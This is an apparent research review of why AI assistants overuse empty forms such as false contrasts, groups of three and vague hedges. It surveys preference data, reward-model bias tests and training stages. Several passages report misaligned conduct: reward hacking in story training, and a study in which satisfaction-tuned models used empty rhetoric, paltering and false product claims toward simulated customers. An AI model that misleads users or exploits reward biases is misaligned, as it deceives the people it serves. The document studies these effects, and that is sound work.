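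All 60 students denied that rhyme makes a saying more accurate, but rhyme still influenced their ratings. Most of the people who rated reversed sentences likewise said that poetic language is no more accurate. Evidently, not believing that a form makes a text more accurate does little to prevent it from influencing readers when nobody has pointed it out.

Pennycook's studies contain a rough test of familiarity, because some of the participants knew who Deepak Chopra was. In the second study, those participants rated the random statements 2.3 on average, and the others rated them 2.6. But the third and fourth studies found no reliable difference. People who have heard of Chopra probably differ from other people in several ways, so even the difference in the second study might have had little to do with familiarity.

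Repetition could also make an empty form more convincing. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh describe an earlier experiment in which people rated unsupported trivia as more likely to be true if they had seen it before. Those people saw whole statements again, whereas a chatbot's user sees the same pattern with new words. A familiar pattern might be easier to read and so more convincing, or the reader might recognise it and stop paying attention.

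An experimenter could test whether repetition changes a form's effect by giving people ten answers from an assistant and having them rate only the last, which contains one false contrast. The earlier nine would contain no false contrasts for some readers and one each for others. The same design would work for groups of three and for hedged closings, for which there is even less evidence. Quintilian thought that a show of hesitation makes a speaker seem honest, but he was describing live speeches in a Roman court. A reader who has seen "it depends" at the end of nine answers may take the tenth as a sign that the writer had nothing to add.

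## Testing whether preference data, reward models and judges favour the forms

If an empty form that slightly impresses readers also earns higher ratings during training, a model can learn to use it habitually. Researchers have tested this by comparing the answers raters chose with those they rejected, by rewriting answers to add or remove a feature, and by changing a single clause. The more closely two versions match apart from the form, the safer it is to attribute any difference in their scores to it. Most of the direct evidence concerns contrasts.

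### Contrasts in preference data

Zamaraeva and colleagues looked for contrasts in four public collections of preference data that developers have used to train open models. GPT-4 rated the 61,000 pairs in UltraFeedback, and GPT-4o rated the 270,000 in the Tülu 3 collection. People rated the 7,000 pairs in HelpSteer2 and the 22,000 in HelpSteer3. Raters tend to choose longer answers, which also have more room for a contrast, so the team's statistical model allows for length:

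log odds of choosing A over B = b × (pattern in A − pattern in B) + c × (log length of A − log length of B)

"Pattern in A" is 1 if the answer contains the pattern at least once and 0 if it doesn't. The odds ratio is e^b, and a value of 1 means the pattern makes no difference. Suppose the odds ratio for "rather than" is 1.37, and only one of two equally long answers contains the phrase. Raters will choose that answer 1.37 times for every time they choose the other, or 58% of the time.

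| Pattern | HelpSteer2 (people) | HelpSteer3 (people) | UltraFeedback (GPT-4) | Tülu 3 (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not only X but Y | 1.41 | 1.13 | 1.39 | 1.14 |
| rather than | 1.37 | 1.24 | 0.99 | 1.09 |
| instead of | 1.23 | 1.31 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| X, not Y | 1.14 | 1.35 | 1.24 | 0.90 |
| not X but Y | 1.06 | 1.25 | 0.94 | 0.81 |

Answers with "not only X but Y" did better in all four collections. Those with "rather than" did better in three, especially the two that people rated. The GPT judges disfavoured "not X but Y" and "instead of", while HelpSteer3's human raters favoured all five patterns. Language models grading each other therefore do not fully explain the preference for contrasts. However, the collections contain different prompts and answers, which may partly explain why people and GPT judges differed.

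These preferences are small. A ratio of 1.24 gives an answer a 55% chance of being chosen, the same as the invented preference in the library calculation. In that calculation, training could turn the small preference into a much larger habit.

The ratios don't show that raters liked the contrasts themselves, because the analysis adjusts for differences in length but not in quality. If a user asks which of two boilers to buy, a knowledgeable answer may well recommend one "rather than" the other, and raters may choose it for the advice.

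The ratios are also a poor guide to which forms have spread. People favoured "instead of" about as much as "rather than", but "instead of" has become rarer in research papers. "X, not Y" has become more common, although GPT-4o's ratings disfavoured it. Commercial developers' preference data may be quite different, and outsiders can't inspect it.

### Rewriting an answer twice

A better test compares a reward model's scores for two versions of the same answer, one with the form and one without. Writing thousands of second versions by hand is slow, so researchers usually generate them with a language model, which tends to change other things as well.

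In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) used film reviews to demonstrate the problem. They added spelling mistakes to reviews that began with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite each review to begin with a consonant. GPT-4o also corrected the spelling, unasked. For one review that began with "It", the reward model's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. Anyone comparing only those two scores would attribute the 2-point rise to the change of first letter.

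The team's solution was to rewrite the rewrite. GPT-4o changed the opening back to "It" and left the spelling correct, and the score stayed at −5.6. A comparison of the two rewritten versions gives the right answer, which is that the first letter makes no difference. The general method is

effect of a feature = average of (score of the rewritten version with the feature − score of the rewritten version without it)

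When Reber and colleagues applied this to leading reward models, they found a much smaller effect of length than a simple comparison of long and short answers suggested. Some of what people call length bias may therefore be a preference for other features of long answers. The odds ratios for "rather than" could likewise partly reflect a preference for other features of the answers that contain it.

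Double rewriting assumes that the rewriter makes the same accidental changes in both directions, and that those changes affect the score equally whether or not the feature is present. The first assumption fails for contrasts, because adding one nearly always lengthens a sentence and removing one shortens it. The second rewrite can't cancel out the difference in length, so a test of contrasts also needs a version of equal length.

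### Vagueness and jargon

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used double rewriting to test five features: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. They made 100 pairs of answers for each feature and collected three human judgments per pair.

Vagueness is the feature most like an empty form. For the vague version, GPT-4o was prompted to write an overview that sounds comprehensive and touches on many aspects without much detail on any. For the specific version, it was prompted to go into more depth on the most relevant aspect, at roughly the same length.

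The study reports two main measures:

skew = share of pairs in which the model prefers the version with the feature

miscalibration = share of pairs in which the model disagrees with the majority of human raters

Suppose the reward model prefers the vague version in pairs 1 to 6 of ten, and people prefer it in pairs 6 and 7. The model's skew is 60% and the human skew is 20%. The model and people disagree on pairs 1 to 5 and on pair 7, so miscalibration is 60%. The study needs both measures because two raters can have identical skews and still disagree about every pair.

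The four reward models preferred the vague answer in about 61% of pairs. They preferred the answer with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, compared with 20.9% for people. On both features, miscalibration (how often the models disagreed with people) was over 50%, the rate expected from random choice, so the models matched human judgment no better than chance. They favoured vagueness but showed little preference either way on jargon, which people disliked.

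The team also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges. The models' preferences differed most from people's on length and vagueness. The models also preferred the answer that agreed with the user in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people did so about half the time.

Correlations show the same gap. Across the five features, having more of a feature correlated weakly and negatively with human preferences (−0.12 on average) and moderately and positively with reward-model preferences (+0.36). List formatting was a large exception, because human preference for it was nearly as strong as reward-model preference.

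The gap may come from the data used to train these reward models. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one answer contained jargon, raters had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. Jargon often accompanies real expertise in ordinary answers, so raters may have chosen answers for their expertise while the reward models learned to reward the jargon. When Bharadwaj and colleagues added jargon to an answer and kept the rest much the same, people mostly rejected the version with jargon.

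The vagueness result needs some caution because the judges knew what the study was about. The questions were about research on language processing, so three of the researchers judged the pairs themselves. They agreed well with one another.

List formatting may also explain some of the result. In the study's published example, the specific answer is in paragraphs, while the vague one is eight points with headings such as "Diverse Applications". The same reward models preferred list-like answers in 89.5% of pairs. If GPT-4o tended to write lists when asked to be vague, double rewriting would not remove the effect of the lists, because they would appear in only one of the two versions. Asking for continuous prose in both prompts would be an easy check.

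### Changing one clause

Zamaraeva and colleagues tested the contrast more directly. They took 424 sentences with "rather than" from research papers and scored three versions of each with four Skywork-Reward-V2 models, a family of open reward models. The earlier sentence about computer hardware shows the idea, with a neutral clause invented for this example:

- **Contrast:** "we use the largest configuration rather than summing across all configurations"
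- **Neutral clause:** "we use the largest configuration listed in each paper's hardware section"
- **Deletion:** "we use the largest configuration"

Each version was an assistant's reply to a user who had supplied the previous sentence of the paper and asked for the next one. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the neutral clauses, each within one word of the original clause's length. The table shows average differences in score. Each reward model has its own scale, so the percentages are easier to compare than the scores.

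| Reward model | Contrast minus deletion | Neutral clause minus deletion | Neutral gain as share of contrast gain | Contrast minus neutral clause | Same, 2019 sentences only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.88 | 0.62 | 70% | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.83 | 0.54 | 65% | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.54 | 0.91 | 59% | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 2.46 | 1.33 | 54% | 1.13 | 0.96 |

For Qwen3 8B, the contrast added 1.54 points and the neutral clause added 0.91. So any clause of that length would have produced about 60% of the gain, and a study that only deleted the contrast would have overestimated its effect by a factor of more than two. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the remaining 0.63 points give the contrast a 65% chance of winning against the neutral clause. That is higher than the 58% from the strongest human odds ratio for "rather than", but here the clause makes up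 a large part of a one-sentence answer, while in preference data it might be a few words among several hundred.

Reward models don't always favour extra words. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including three of the four in the table, on school mathematics. It compared incorrect answers of about 180 words with correct answers of either 170 or 480 words. An older model was more likely to pick the correct answer when it was long. Several newer models were less likely to pick it when it was long, apparently because their developers had overcorrected for length bias. So if a reward model scores an answer higher for one extra clause, we can't assume it will do the same for an extra page.

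The neutral clause is also an imperfect control, because it adds content as well as length and each sentence had only one neutral version. The original clause might also fit its context better, since the paper's author wrote it for that spot and Claude wrote the replacement to fill a gap. Testing several neutral clauses per sentence, from different writers, would show how much the choice of clause matters. The team checked whether the contrast made sentences sound more positive, but this didn't explain the gain.

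The contrast's advantage over the neutral clause was smaller in the 90 sentences from 2019, and clear for only two of the four reward models. For Qwen3 8B, the advantage was 0.26 points in the 2019 sentences, which implies about 0.73 in the 2026 ones. Something else about recent contrasts, such as their vocabulary, may raise their scores. Fein and colleagues found that rewards correlate with how typical a response is of a particular language model's style. The correlation averaged only about 0.1 in either direction, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some pairings. If many of the 2026 papers were written with a model's help, higher rewards for that style could explain some of the difference between the years.

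Three of the four reward models also gave a larger bonus to the clauses that had annoyed the study's first annotator, after allowing for clause length. There was no clear difference when using the second annotator's labels. This comparison used only 40 annoying clauses from the first annotator and 26 from the second, so it is only weak evidence that reward models can favour clauses that readers dislike.

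### Needed and unneeded contrasts

Rewarding contrasts would do less harm if the reward went mainly to contrasts that correct something. Peng and colleagues tested whether it does, using the Mandarin construction for "not X, but Y". They compared each original answer with a reordered version ("Y, not X") and with one that kept only Y. Reordering keeps both alternatives in the sentence, so that comparison mostly avoids differences in length and content.

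Three of the five reward models favoured the original order even where the correction was unneeded, scoring it higher in 68% to 77% of the comparisons that weren't tied. A fourth favoured it less strongly, and the fifth favoured the reordered version. The editing might have made some answers clumsier, so the team repeated the comparison on only the pairs that another language model had rated equal in quality. The same three reward models still scored the original order higher 73% to 78% of the time. This shows a preference for one kind of contrast over another, which is narrower than a preference for contrasts in general.

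Two language models also acted as judges. Their scores range from 0 (never preferring the original) to 1 (always preferring it), and 0.5 is a tie. The table covers contrasts in which nothing in the context had raised the rejected alternative.

| Judge | Original against Y alone | Original against reordered version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.630 | 0.563 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 0.519 | 0.517 |

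GPT-6.1-sol scored the text nearly the same with or without the contrast, while Claude scored it clearly higher with the contrast. Neither judge's scores changed by more than 0.005 when the correction was needed. This is surprising because deleting a needed correction deprives the reader of something, so a good judge should penalise it more.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 had also labelled the contrasts as needed or unneeded, and the researchers then audited its labels. So it could identify a contrast that the context didn't call for when it followed a step-by-step guide, but it still preferred the answer with that contrast when it compared whole answers. A developer who uses a language model as a judge might get better results by asking about the contrast explicitly. But if many of the labels are wrong, those errors alone could hide a real difference between needed and unneeded uses.

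### Statements that only sound profound

Language models can also overrate sentences that have no clear meaning. *Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness* (Herrera-Berg, Vergara Browne and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 and several smaller models with the random-buzzword statements and five-point scale that Pennycook's team had used with people. The models' ratings averaged 3.70, compared with 2.56 for people.

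GPT-4 overrated mundane facts and motivational quotations about as much as the meaningless statements, so it may have given high ratings to everything. Most of the smaller models overrated the meaningless statements in particular. Asking the models to reason step by step made no difference, but showing GPT-4 a few examples with ratings brought its ratings into line with people's. This suggests that it could tell the statements apart but was using the scale differently from people.

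A version of Llama 2 trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback rated every kind of statement as more profound than a version without that training did, which suggests that the training raises these ratings. This evidence comes from only one pair of models, both now very old.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* provides more recent evidence from a model trained to write stories that a preference reward model would score highly. The paper lists the faults that the researchers' software began to penalise as training went on.

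The earliest fault on this 2026 paper's list of penalties, from step 10 of training, is dialogue in which characters exchange dramatic lines that contradict each other or go in circles, "creating the illusion of depth without coherent meaning". Excessive length appears only at step 25. The reward model had probably been giving the incoherent dialogue good scores, though the list doesn't show how high they were.

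### Tricolons and hedged syntheses

Direct tests of whether reward models favour tricolons (groups of three) or hedged syntheses are hard to find. *SlopBench* (2026) counts tricolons among its markers of models' writing but doesn't test whether anything rewards them. In two kinds of text, the typical model used tricolons no more often than people did, but in another it used them at least three times as often. A reward test should therefore use prompts from several genres, because a result from one may not hold in another.

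The indirect evidence on hedged syntheses is mixed. Bharadwaj's reward models favoured broad answers that commit to little, and the vague answer in the published example ends with the claim that "the exploration continues to evolve". But all five reward models in Fein and colleagues' study penalised openly expressed doubt. When the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before a correct answer, the reward models' accuracy at picking it over an incorrect one fell by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, the reward models preferred the one without the hedge.

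These results may be compatible. A reward model could easily penalise "I'm not entirely sure", which expresses doubt, and reward "The right decision will ultimately depend on the library's own circumstances", which avoids commitment but sounds quite confident. An assistant trained on those rewards would learn to avoid commitment without ever expressing doubt. A single experiment could test this by including both sentences.

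### A two-by-two test

A more informative test would vary the form and the content separately. Suppose the parish council asks about Sunday opening, and each answer has two sentences. The first either contains a false contrast or makes a plain remark of the same length:

- "Sunday opening is not about a door, it is about the village."
- "Sunday opening would be a good thing for people in the village."

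The second either gives the council a useful figure or fills the same space without one:

- "Each Sunday would cost £90 in staff time."
- "Each Sunday would take up some staff time."

This makes four possible answers. The table gives invented average scores from three reward models, over many questions of this kind.

| Reward model | Neither | Contrast only | Figure only | Both | Gain from contrast without figure | Gain from contrast with figure |
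|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| B | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

In all three, the contrast adds 0.4 points on average, so an experiment that only added and removed contrasts couldn't distinguish them. The difference appears in the interaction:

interaction = gain from the contrast with the figure − gain from the contrast without it

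This is −0.4 for A, 0 for B and +0.8 for C. Reward model A favours the contrast most when the answer contains no figure, so an assistant could use the contrast as a partial substitute for information. B raises the score by the same amount with or without a figure. C raises it only when the answer also contains a figure, which would still encourage too many contrasts but wouldn't improve the score of an empty answer.

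Under A, "figure only" scores 0.4 points higher than "contrast only". By the Bradley-Terry formula, it would be preferred 60% of the time, so the empty "contrast only" answer would win 40% of the time. Under C, "figure only" leads by 1 point and would win 73% of the time.

The same design works for the other forms, as long as the versions have similar lengths. These examples would need some adjustment for that:

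| Version | Group of three | Balanced closing |
|---|---|---|
| Form and content | "It would offer a crèche, free printing and a homework club." | "There are arguments on both sides, and it depends on whether volunteers can cover the desk." |
| Form only | "It would be warm, welcoming and inviting." | "There are arguments on both sides, and it depends on the library's circumstances." |
| Content only | "It would offer a crèche. There would also be free printing and a homework club." | "Open on Sundays if volunteers can cover the desk." |
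| Neither | "It would be a pleasant place to visit." | "Sunday opening is worth considering." |

The test needs many questions because, if each score is equally noisy, detecting an interaction takes about four times as many as detecting an average gain of the same size. The test should also include reward models from several families and a group of human raters. If the human scores also look like A's, the problem begins with the raters, and a reward model that matched them perfectly would still reward empty contrasts.

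When a contrast might correct a real belief, an experimenter can keep the answers fixed and vary the prompt. One prompt says that a councillor expects heating to be the main cost, and the other doesn't mention heating. The reward model scores "The main cost is staff, not heating" and "The main cost is staff" after each prompt. The answer with "not heating" should score higher relative to the other answer after the first prompt than after the second. Because both prompts use the same pair of answers, length and style can't explain a change in the gap between the answers' scores.

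## Tracing the habit to stages of training

Reward models often score a sentence slightly higher when it contains a contrast. This bonus can explain how assistants write only if training magnifies it and models learn the form at the stage where developers apply the reward. The math of magnification is simple, but evidence about the stages is harder to find because commercial developers don't publish their training data and most direct tests use small open models.

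### How a slight preference can become a habit

In the library calculation, training multiplied the odds of one answer against another by e^(reward gap/β). The same rule holds for a form across all of a model's answers. To derive it, sort the answers into those that contain the form and those that don't. Let q be the share that contain it before training, p the share afterwards, and g the extra reward that the form earns. Training looks for the p that maximises

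p × g − β × [p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

The first term is the reward gained by using the form. The bracket measures how far the model has moved from its old habits, and β sets the price of moving. At the best value of p, using the form slightly more often would add exactly as much penalty as reward. Setting the derivative to zero gives

log(p/(1 − p)) = log(q/(1 − q)) + g/β

so training multiplies the odds of the form by e^(g/β).

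The reward gap g can be estimated from preference data. In the Bradley-Terry model, it is the logarithm of the odds that raters choose the answer with the form. The human raters of HelpSteer3 favoured "rather than" with an odds ratio of 1.24, so g is log 1.24, or 0.215. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds that an answer contains the phrase by e^2.15, or about 8.6. If 5% of the model's answers contained the phrase before training, about 31% would contain it afterwards (the odds rise from 0.053 to 0.45).

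The result changes a lot with the inputs:

| Odds ratio due to the form itself | β | Share of answers with the form, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.24 | 0.05 | 80% |
| 1.24 | 0.1 | 31% |
| 1.24 | 0.5 | 7% |
| 1.11 | 0.1 | 13% |
| 0.81 | 0.1 | 0.6% |

The most doubtful assumption is that the form itself causes the preference. Part of the 1.24 odds ratio may come from good advice that happened to include the phrase. If the form causes only half the effect on the log scale, its own odds ratio is 1.11, and the share rises to 13%. The last row uses GPT-4o's ratio for "not X but Y" in the Tülu 3 data. GPT-4o slightly disfavoured the form, so under the same calculation it nearly disappears.

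The calculation also assumes that the reward model has learned the raters' preference exactly and that training continues to the maximum, though developers usually stop earlier. The value of β means little without the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. The odds ratio compares answers that contain the phrase at least once with answers that don't, so the formula predicts how many answers will have a contrast, but not whether a model will put eight of them in one paper.

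### Promotional text in pretraining

Reward training multiplies the odds of what a model writes, so it can't produce a form whose odds start at zero. The model has to learn the form earlier, and its pretraining text contains plenty of examples. Boggia points to advertising copy, motivational posts and landing pages, where emphatic contrasts go with higher engagement, but calls this influence plausible and unmeasured. Oremus's Atlantic article *The Most Famous AI Writing Tic Is Also the Most Mysterious* (2026) adds well-known human examples, such as the pizza slogan "It's not delivery. It's DiGiorno."

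Evidence about style in general suggests that the overuse does not also come mainly from pretraining. If it did, base models should overuse the forms at least as much as the assistants built from them. Alex Reinhart and colleagues gave models 500 words of human text, asked for the next 500, and measured 66 features of grammar and wording. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) summarizes the results: models trained to follow instructions used present participial clauses two to five times as often as people did, and nouns made from other words, such as "implementation", 1.5 to 2 times as often. The base versions of Llama came closer to human writing than the tuned versions. Boggia reports from the same study that larger models still differed from people.

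The figure for participial clauses includes trailing comments such as "highlighting the importance of mentorship", but it also includes useful clauses and doesn't measure contrasts or hedged endings.

*AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) reports a similar result from a benchmark in English and Czech, where base models generally matched human style better than instruction-tuned ones. To make such a comparison fair, *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) takes the average difference between a model's passage and a comparable human one, then scales it by how much two consecutive human passages differ. This keeps ordinary variation within a book or an article from looking like a failure of the model.

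*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) found less varied grammar and vocabulary in newer instruction-tuned models than in base models from before 2023. The variety in human news writing stayed about the same over time. But the two groups of models differ in age as well as training, so the comparison can't show which reduced the variety.

Juzek and Ward investigated why models overuse single words such as "delve" and "intricate". According to Boggia's summary, they found no evidence that the models' architecture, the method of choosing each word, or the raw training data was responsible. Their comparisons of models were consistent with a role for human feedback, but they left the question open. Boggia argues that if preference tuning can make models overuse a word, it can also make them overuse a construction. That is reasonable, though a contrast can serve more purposes in a sentence than "delve"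 can, so the two might spread for different reasons.

Pretraining text also changes over time. Elyas Masrour, an engineer at Pangram, which makes AI-text detection software, told Oremus that a habit is very hard to remove once it has entered the models, partly because developers train new models on text from older ones. Web text from 2025 would contain many more machine-written contrasts than web text from 2020, so a model trained on it would have more of them in its training data. This could explain part of the difference between GPT-4o, which seldom used "rather than" in research papers, and its successors. It wouldn't explain why the first models to overuse the form did so.

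### Preference tuning

Liang and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of emptiness before and after preference training. They compared two small open models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, with versions trained by reinforcement learning to satisfy users immediately. The training used a simulated shop in which the assistant might know a product's features but the customer could see only its price.

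Another language model, o3-mini, then checked the answers for four kinds of wording. These included empty rhetoric (fluent text that seems persuasive but offers no fact or advice a reader could use), weasel words (vague expressions such as "many experts say") and paltering (misleading people with true statements). The table gives the reported increases after training.

| Kind of wording | Simulated shop | 100 assistant roles | Political questions |
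|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | 39.8% | 9.4% | 6.1% |
| Weasel words | 26.8% | 9.9% | 9.8% |
| Paltering | 57.8% | 7.9% | 4.1% |
| Unverified claims | 55.6% | 9.4% | 4.2% |

The training made the text emptier, but it also raised user satisfaction, which was its aim. More than 80% of the trained models' answers in the shop got the top rating. Empty rhetoric also increased in settings outside the shop, though much less.

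This training gave the models a strong incentive to mislead. When the assistant had no information about a feature the customer wanted, it claimed in 20.9% of cases before training that the product had the feature, and in 84.5% afterwards. A commercial developer would presumably try to prevent that, so the increase may be smaller in a product like ChatGPT.

The measure of emptiness is also shaky. Human raters agreed little about empty rhetoric and no better about the other three kinds of wording, with alphas as low as 0.03. The o3-mini judge matched the majority of raters in 70% to 90% of cases, and in every case where at least 80% of raters agreed. Since the same judge scored the models before and after training, a constant tendency to be too strict would largely cancel out. An error would remain if training gave answers a salesman's tone that the judge mistook for emptiness. The similar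 increases in all four categories across the assistant roles are consistent with such an error.

The study doesn't count contrasts, tricolons or hedged endings. Zamaraeva and colleagues tested contrasts directly with Tülu 3 8B, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Each copy wrote research papers from the same titles and abstracts. The table shows how often "rather than" appeared per 1,000 words in the first drafts.

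| Writer | Papers with the phrase, 2019 titles (of 45) | Rate | Papers with the phrase, 2026 titles (of 46) | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original authors | 9 | 0.07 | 44 | 1.11 |
| Tülu after supervised fine-tuning | 3 | 0.04 | 11 | 0.44 |
| Tülu after preference optimisation | 6 | 0.09 | 12 | 0.22 |
| Tülu after checkable rewards | 3 | 0.04 | 13 | 0.21 |

Neither later stage raised the rate. For 2026 titles, it fell by about half between the start and end of preference optimisation, and "X, not Y" was almost absent throughout. So preference optimisation doesn't necessarily make a model write contrasts.

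The test is too small to detect a moderate effect. The three copies used the phrase only 23, 21 and 26 times across all their first drafts, including some papers that the table leaves out. A sevenfold rise would have been obvious, but an increase of a third could easily have gone unnoticed.

Tülu's preference data also did little to encourage the form. GPT-4o's ratings slightly favoured "rather than" but disfavoured "X, not Y" and "not X but Y". The formula predicts little or no growth from such data, so Tülu's low rates don't contradict it. A stronger test would be to train the same starting model once on Tülu's data and once on the human ratings in HelpSteer3, which favoured all these forms. If only the copy trained on HelpSteer3 began to write more contrasts, the difference in preferences would be a good explanation.

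The results for Claude suggest that a training recipe doesn't by itself determine the rate of emphatic contrasts. Boggia treats the three sizes of Claude as products of one alignment process. In speeches, the smallest used about 15 per 10,000 words, roughly the human rate, while the two larger ones used 37 and 46. These figures are imprecise because there were only about six passages from each size. Larger models may be better at learning what training rewards, or at imitating a grand speech on request.

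### Training for honesty and calibration

A developer who wants an assistant to avoid overclaiming may reward answers that sound careful. Zamaraeva and colleagues suggest that contrasts are an easy way to sound careful, because the model can mention a stronger claim and decline to make it. A model can show restraint in a few words by writing "a hypothesis rather than a tested mechanism."

The pattern of disavowals fits this idea. The team found no disavowals among 90 uses of "rather than" in papers from 2019 or among 46 by GPT-4o, but found 19 among 67 by GPT-5.6-sol. When models revised their papers after a critical review, the share of disavowals rose from 11% to 23% for two Claude models and from 6% to 26% for GPT-6-sol.

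UltraFeedback, one of the public preference collections, already contains a randomised experiment. It has 256,000 model-written answers, each produced with a randomly chosen principle added to the instructions. Some instructions asked for honesty, which the collection defines as knowing what one doesn't know and expressing uncertainty. Others asked for helpfulness, truthfulness, harmlessness or a stated level of confidence. Because the principles were assigned at random, any systematic difference in wording between answers written under different principles must come from the instructions.

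The odds ratios below compare each principle with helpfulness, after allowing for the source of the question, the model and the answer's length.

| Pattern | Honesty | Stated confidence | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| not X but Y | 1.34 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| rather than | 1.15 | 0.85 | 1.08 |
| instead of | 1.13 | 0.79 | 1.07 |
| not only X but Y | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.84 |

If 10% of helpful answers contained each pattern, an honesty instruction would raise "rather than" to about 11% and "not X but Y" to 13%, and lower "not only X but Y" to 7%. The models used fewer phrases that add to a claim and more that correct or limit one. Asking for a stated confidence level raised none of the patterns, possibly because "I am about 70% sure" already shows the caution that a model might otherwise show by rejecting a stronger claim.

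This is good evidence that a general request for honesty changes which contrasts a model uses. The effects are small, though, and come from 2023 models, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, answering ordinary questions. The experiment also changed only the instructions. Training on a reward for honesty might have a larger or different effect.

UltraFeedback's ratings don't fit the theory well. GPT-4 rated these answers partly on honesty, so the forms that an honesty instruction encourages should have scored well. But GPT-4's ratings neither favoured nor disfavoured "rather than", disfavoured "not X but Y", and clearly favoured "not only X but Y", which the honesty instruction had made rarer. The honesty scores may still have favoured corrections but been outweighed by the scores for other qualities. Comparing the patterns with the honesty scores alone would show whether they did favour corrections.

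### Rewards for checkable answers

Eryk Salvaggio proposes a different source in Cybernetic Forests' *It's Not Just X. It's Y* (2026). In reinforcement learning with checkable answers, a model works toward a solution in writing, and training makes the wording that led to correct solutions more likely. Salvaggio compares this to two friends trying to remember which day they saw a strange dog. One suggests Thursday, but the other was out of town that day. They try Wednesday, reject that too, and settle on Friday. Rejecting wrong answers helps them find the right one, so a model that learned to talk this way would often write "not X".

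Salvaggio offers this as a suspicion and reports no measurements. The timing does fit, since GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-6-sol reason before they answer and use "rather than" heavily, while the older GPT-4o rarely uses it. But the newer models must differ from GPT-4o in many other ways, including their preference data and the web text they learned from.

The last stage of Tülu's training used checkable rewards and didn't increase contrasts, which is some evidence against the theory. Commercial models may go through much more of this training, so it could still have an effect on them.

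The theory also doesn't yet explain empty contrasts, which reject something nobody proposed. In the conversation about the dog, the contrasts were useful because each rejected day was somebody's real guess. For the theory to hold, the habit would have to spread from the model's reasoning to its finished prose, and continue there when no wrong answer needs rejecting. A developer could check this by counting contrasts separately in the reasoning and in the final answers, before and after this stage of training. If the theory is right, contrasts should increase first in the reasoning.

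Writing out reasoning may make answers emptier even without further training. When Liang and colleagues had several models reason step by step in a marked section before answering, empty rhetoric and paltering consistently increased. For GPT-4o-mini, empty rhetoric rose by 20.9% and paltering by 11.5%. Most of the models used fewer weasel words, however. The instruction didn't change the models' weights, so the increase can't have come from a new reward. The model continues from its own reasoning, and the announcements and repetitions there may carry over into the answer.

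Other instructions had effects of similar size. Asking GPT-4o-mini to serve both a customer and a company with conflicting interests raised empty rhetoric by 16.0%. Adding a political viewpoint to questions raised the share of Llama-3.3-70b's answers that contained empty rhetoric from 4% to 36%. So if an assistant's answers become emptier after an update, the developer should check whether the system prompt changed before blaming training.

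### Writing one word at a time

Some explanations start from the fact that a language model writes one token at a time and can't delete what it has written. Boggia rejects the strong version of the idea that models therefore correct themselves as they go, because a well-trained model usually produces the word it needs at the first attempt. Boggia gives generation a smaller role. A model's first version goes straight to the reader, whereas a human writer may cut a pompous contrast from a draft before anyone sees it.

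Oremus reports a more specific theory from several experts. When a sentence begins "This is", the model must choose among many possible descriptions, most of them risky. Continuing with "not just" is safe and postpones that choice. The model can then write the obvious description first, which makes a more striking one easier to predict.

That could well help to explain "This is not just a course, it is a journey". It fits "rather than" and "X, not Y" badly, because in both of these the chosen description comes first. The model has already selected that description, which is the hard part, before it writes "rather than" or "not". Yet these two patterns grew the most in research papers.

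Phrases such as "implicit rather than explicit" might also arise partly because models represent opposites in similar ways. Models represent each word as a long list of numbers, and words that occur in similar contexts get similar lists. "Hot" and "cold" both describe weather and coffee, so their lists can be similar even though their meanings conflict. A model that is about to write one might then be more likely to add the other. However, it is hard to find an experiment that links the similarity of two words' lists to how often a model contrasts the words. Many false contrasts also don't use opposites, such as those between "course" and "journey" or "mirror" and "portal".

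The differences between models and between phrases are also hard to explain with either idea. GPT-4o and Tülu write one token at a time and represent words as lists of numbers, as GPT-6-sol does, but they seldom use "rather than" in papers. If opposites were simply easy to add, "instead of" and "as opposed to" should have spread as well, but both became rarer. Word-by-word generation may make contrasts easy to produce, but something else must lead some models to produce so many and to prefer certain wordings.

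### What developers have disclosed

*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes in detail how OpenAI traced ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins to a reward. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers. Answers to users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the mentions, about 78 times as many per answer as elsewhere.

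To find the cause, OpenAI compared how each reward scored answers to the same training task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward for the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to answers with the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. As training continued, the words also spread to answers without the Nerdy instruction, at nearly the same relative rate. Salvaggio's theory depends on a similar spread, from reasoning to finished prose.

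The habit carried over to GPT-5.5, which mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI found many such mentions in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. The company describes a loop in which training rewards a habit, developers reuse the model's answers as training examples, and the next model starts with more of the habit.

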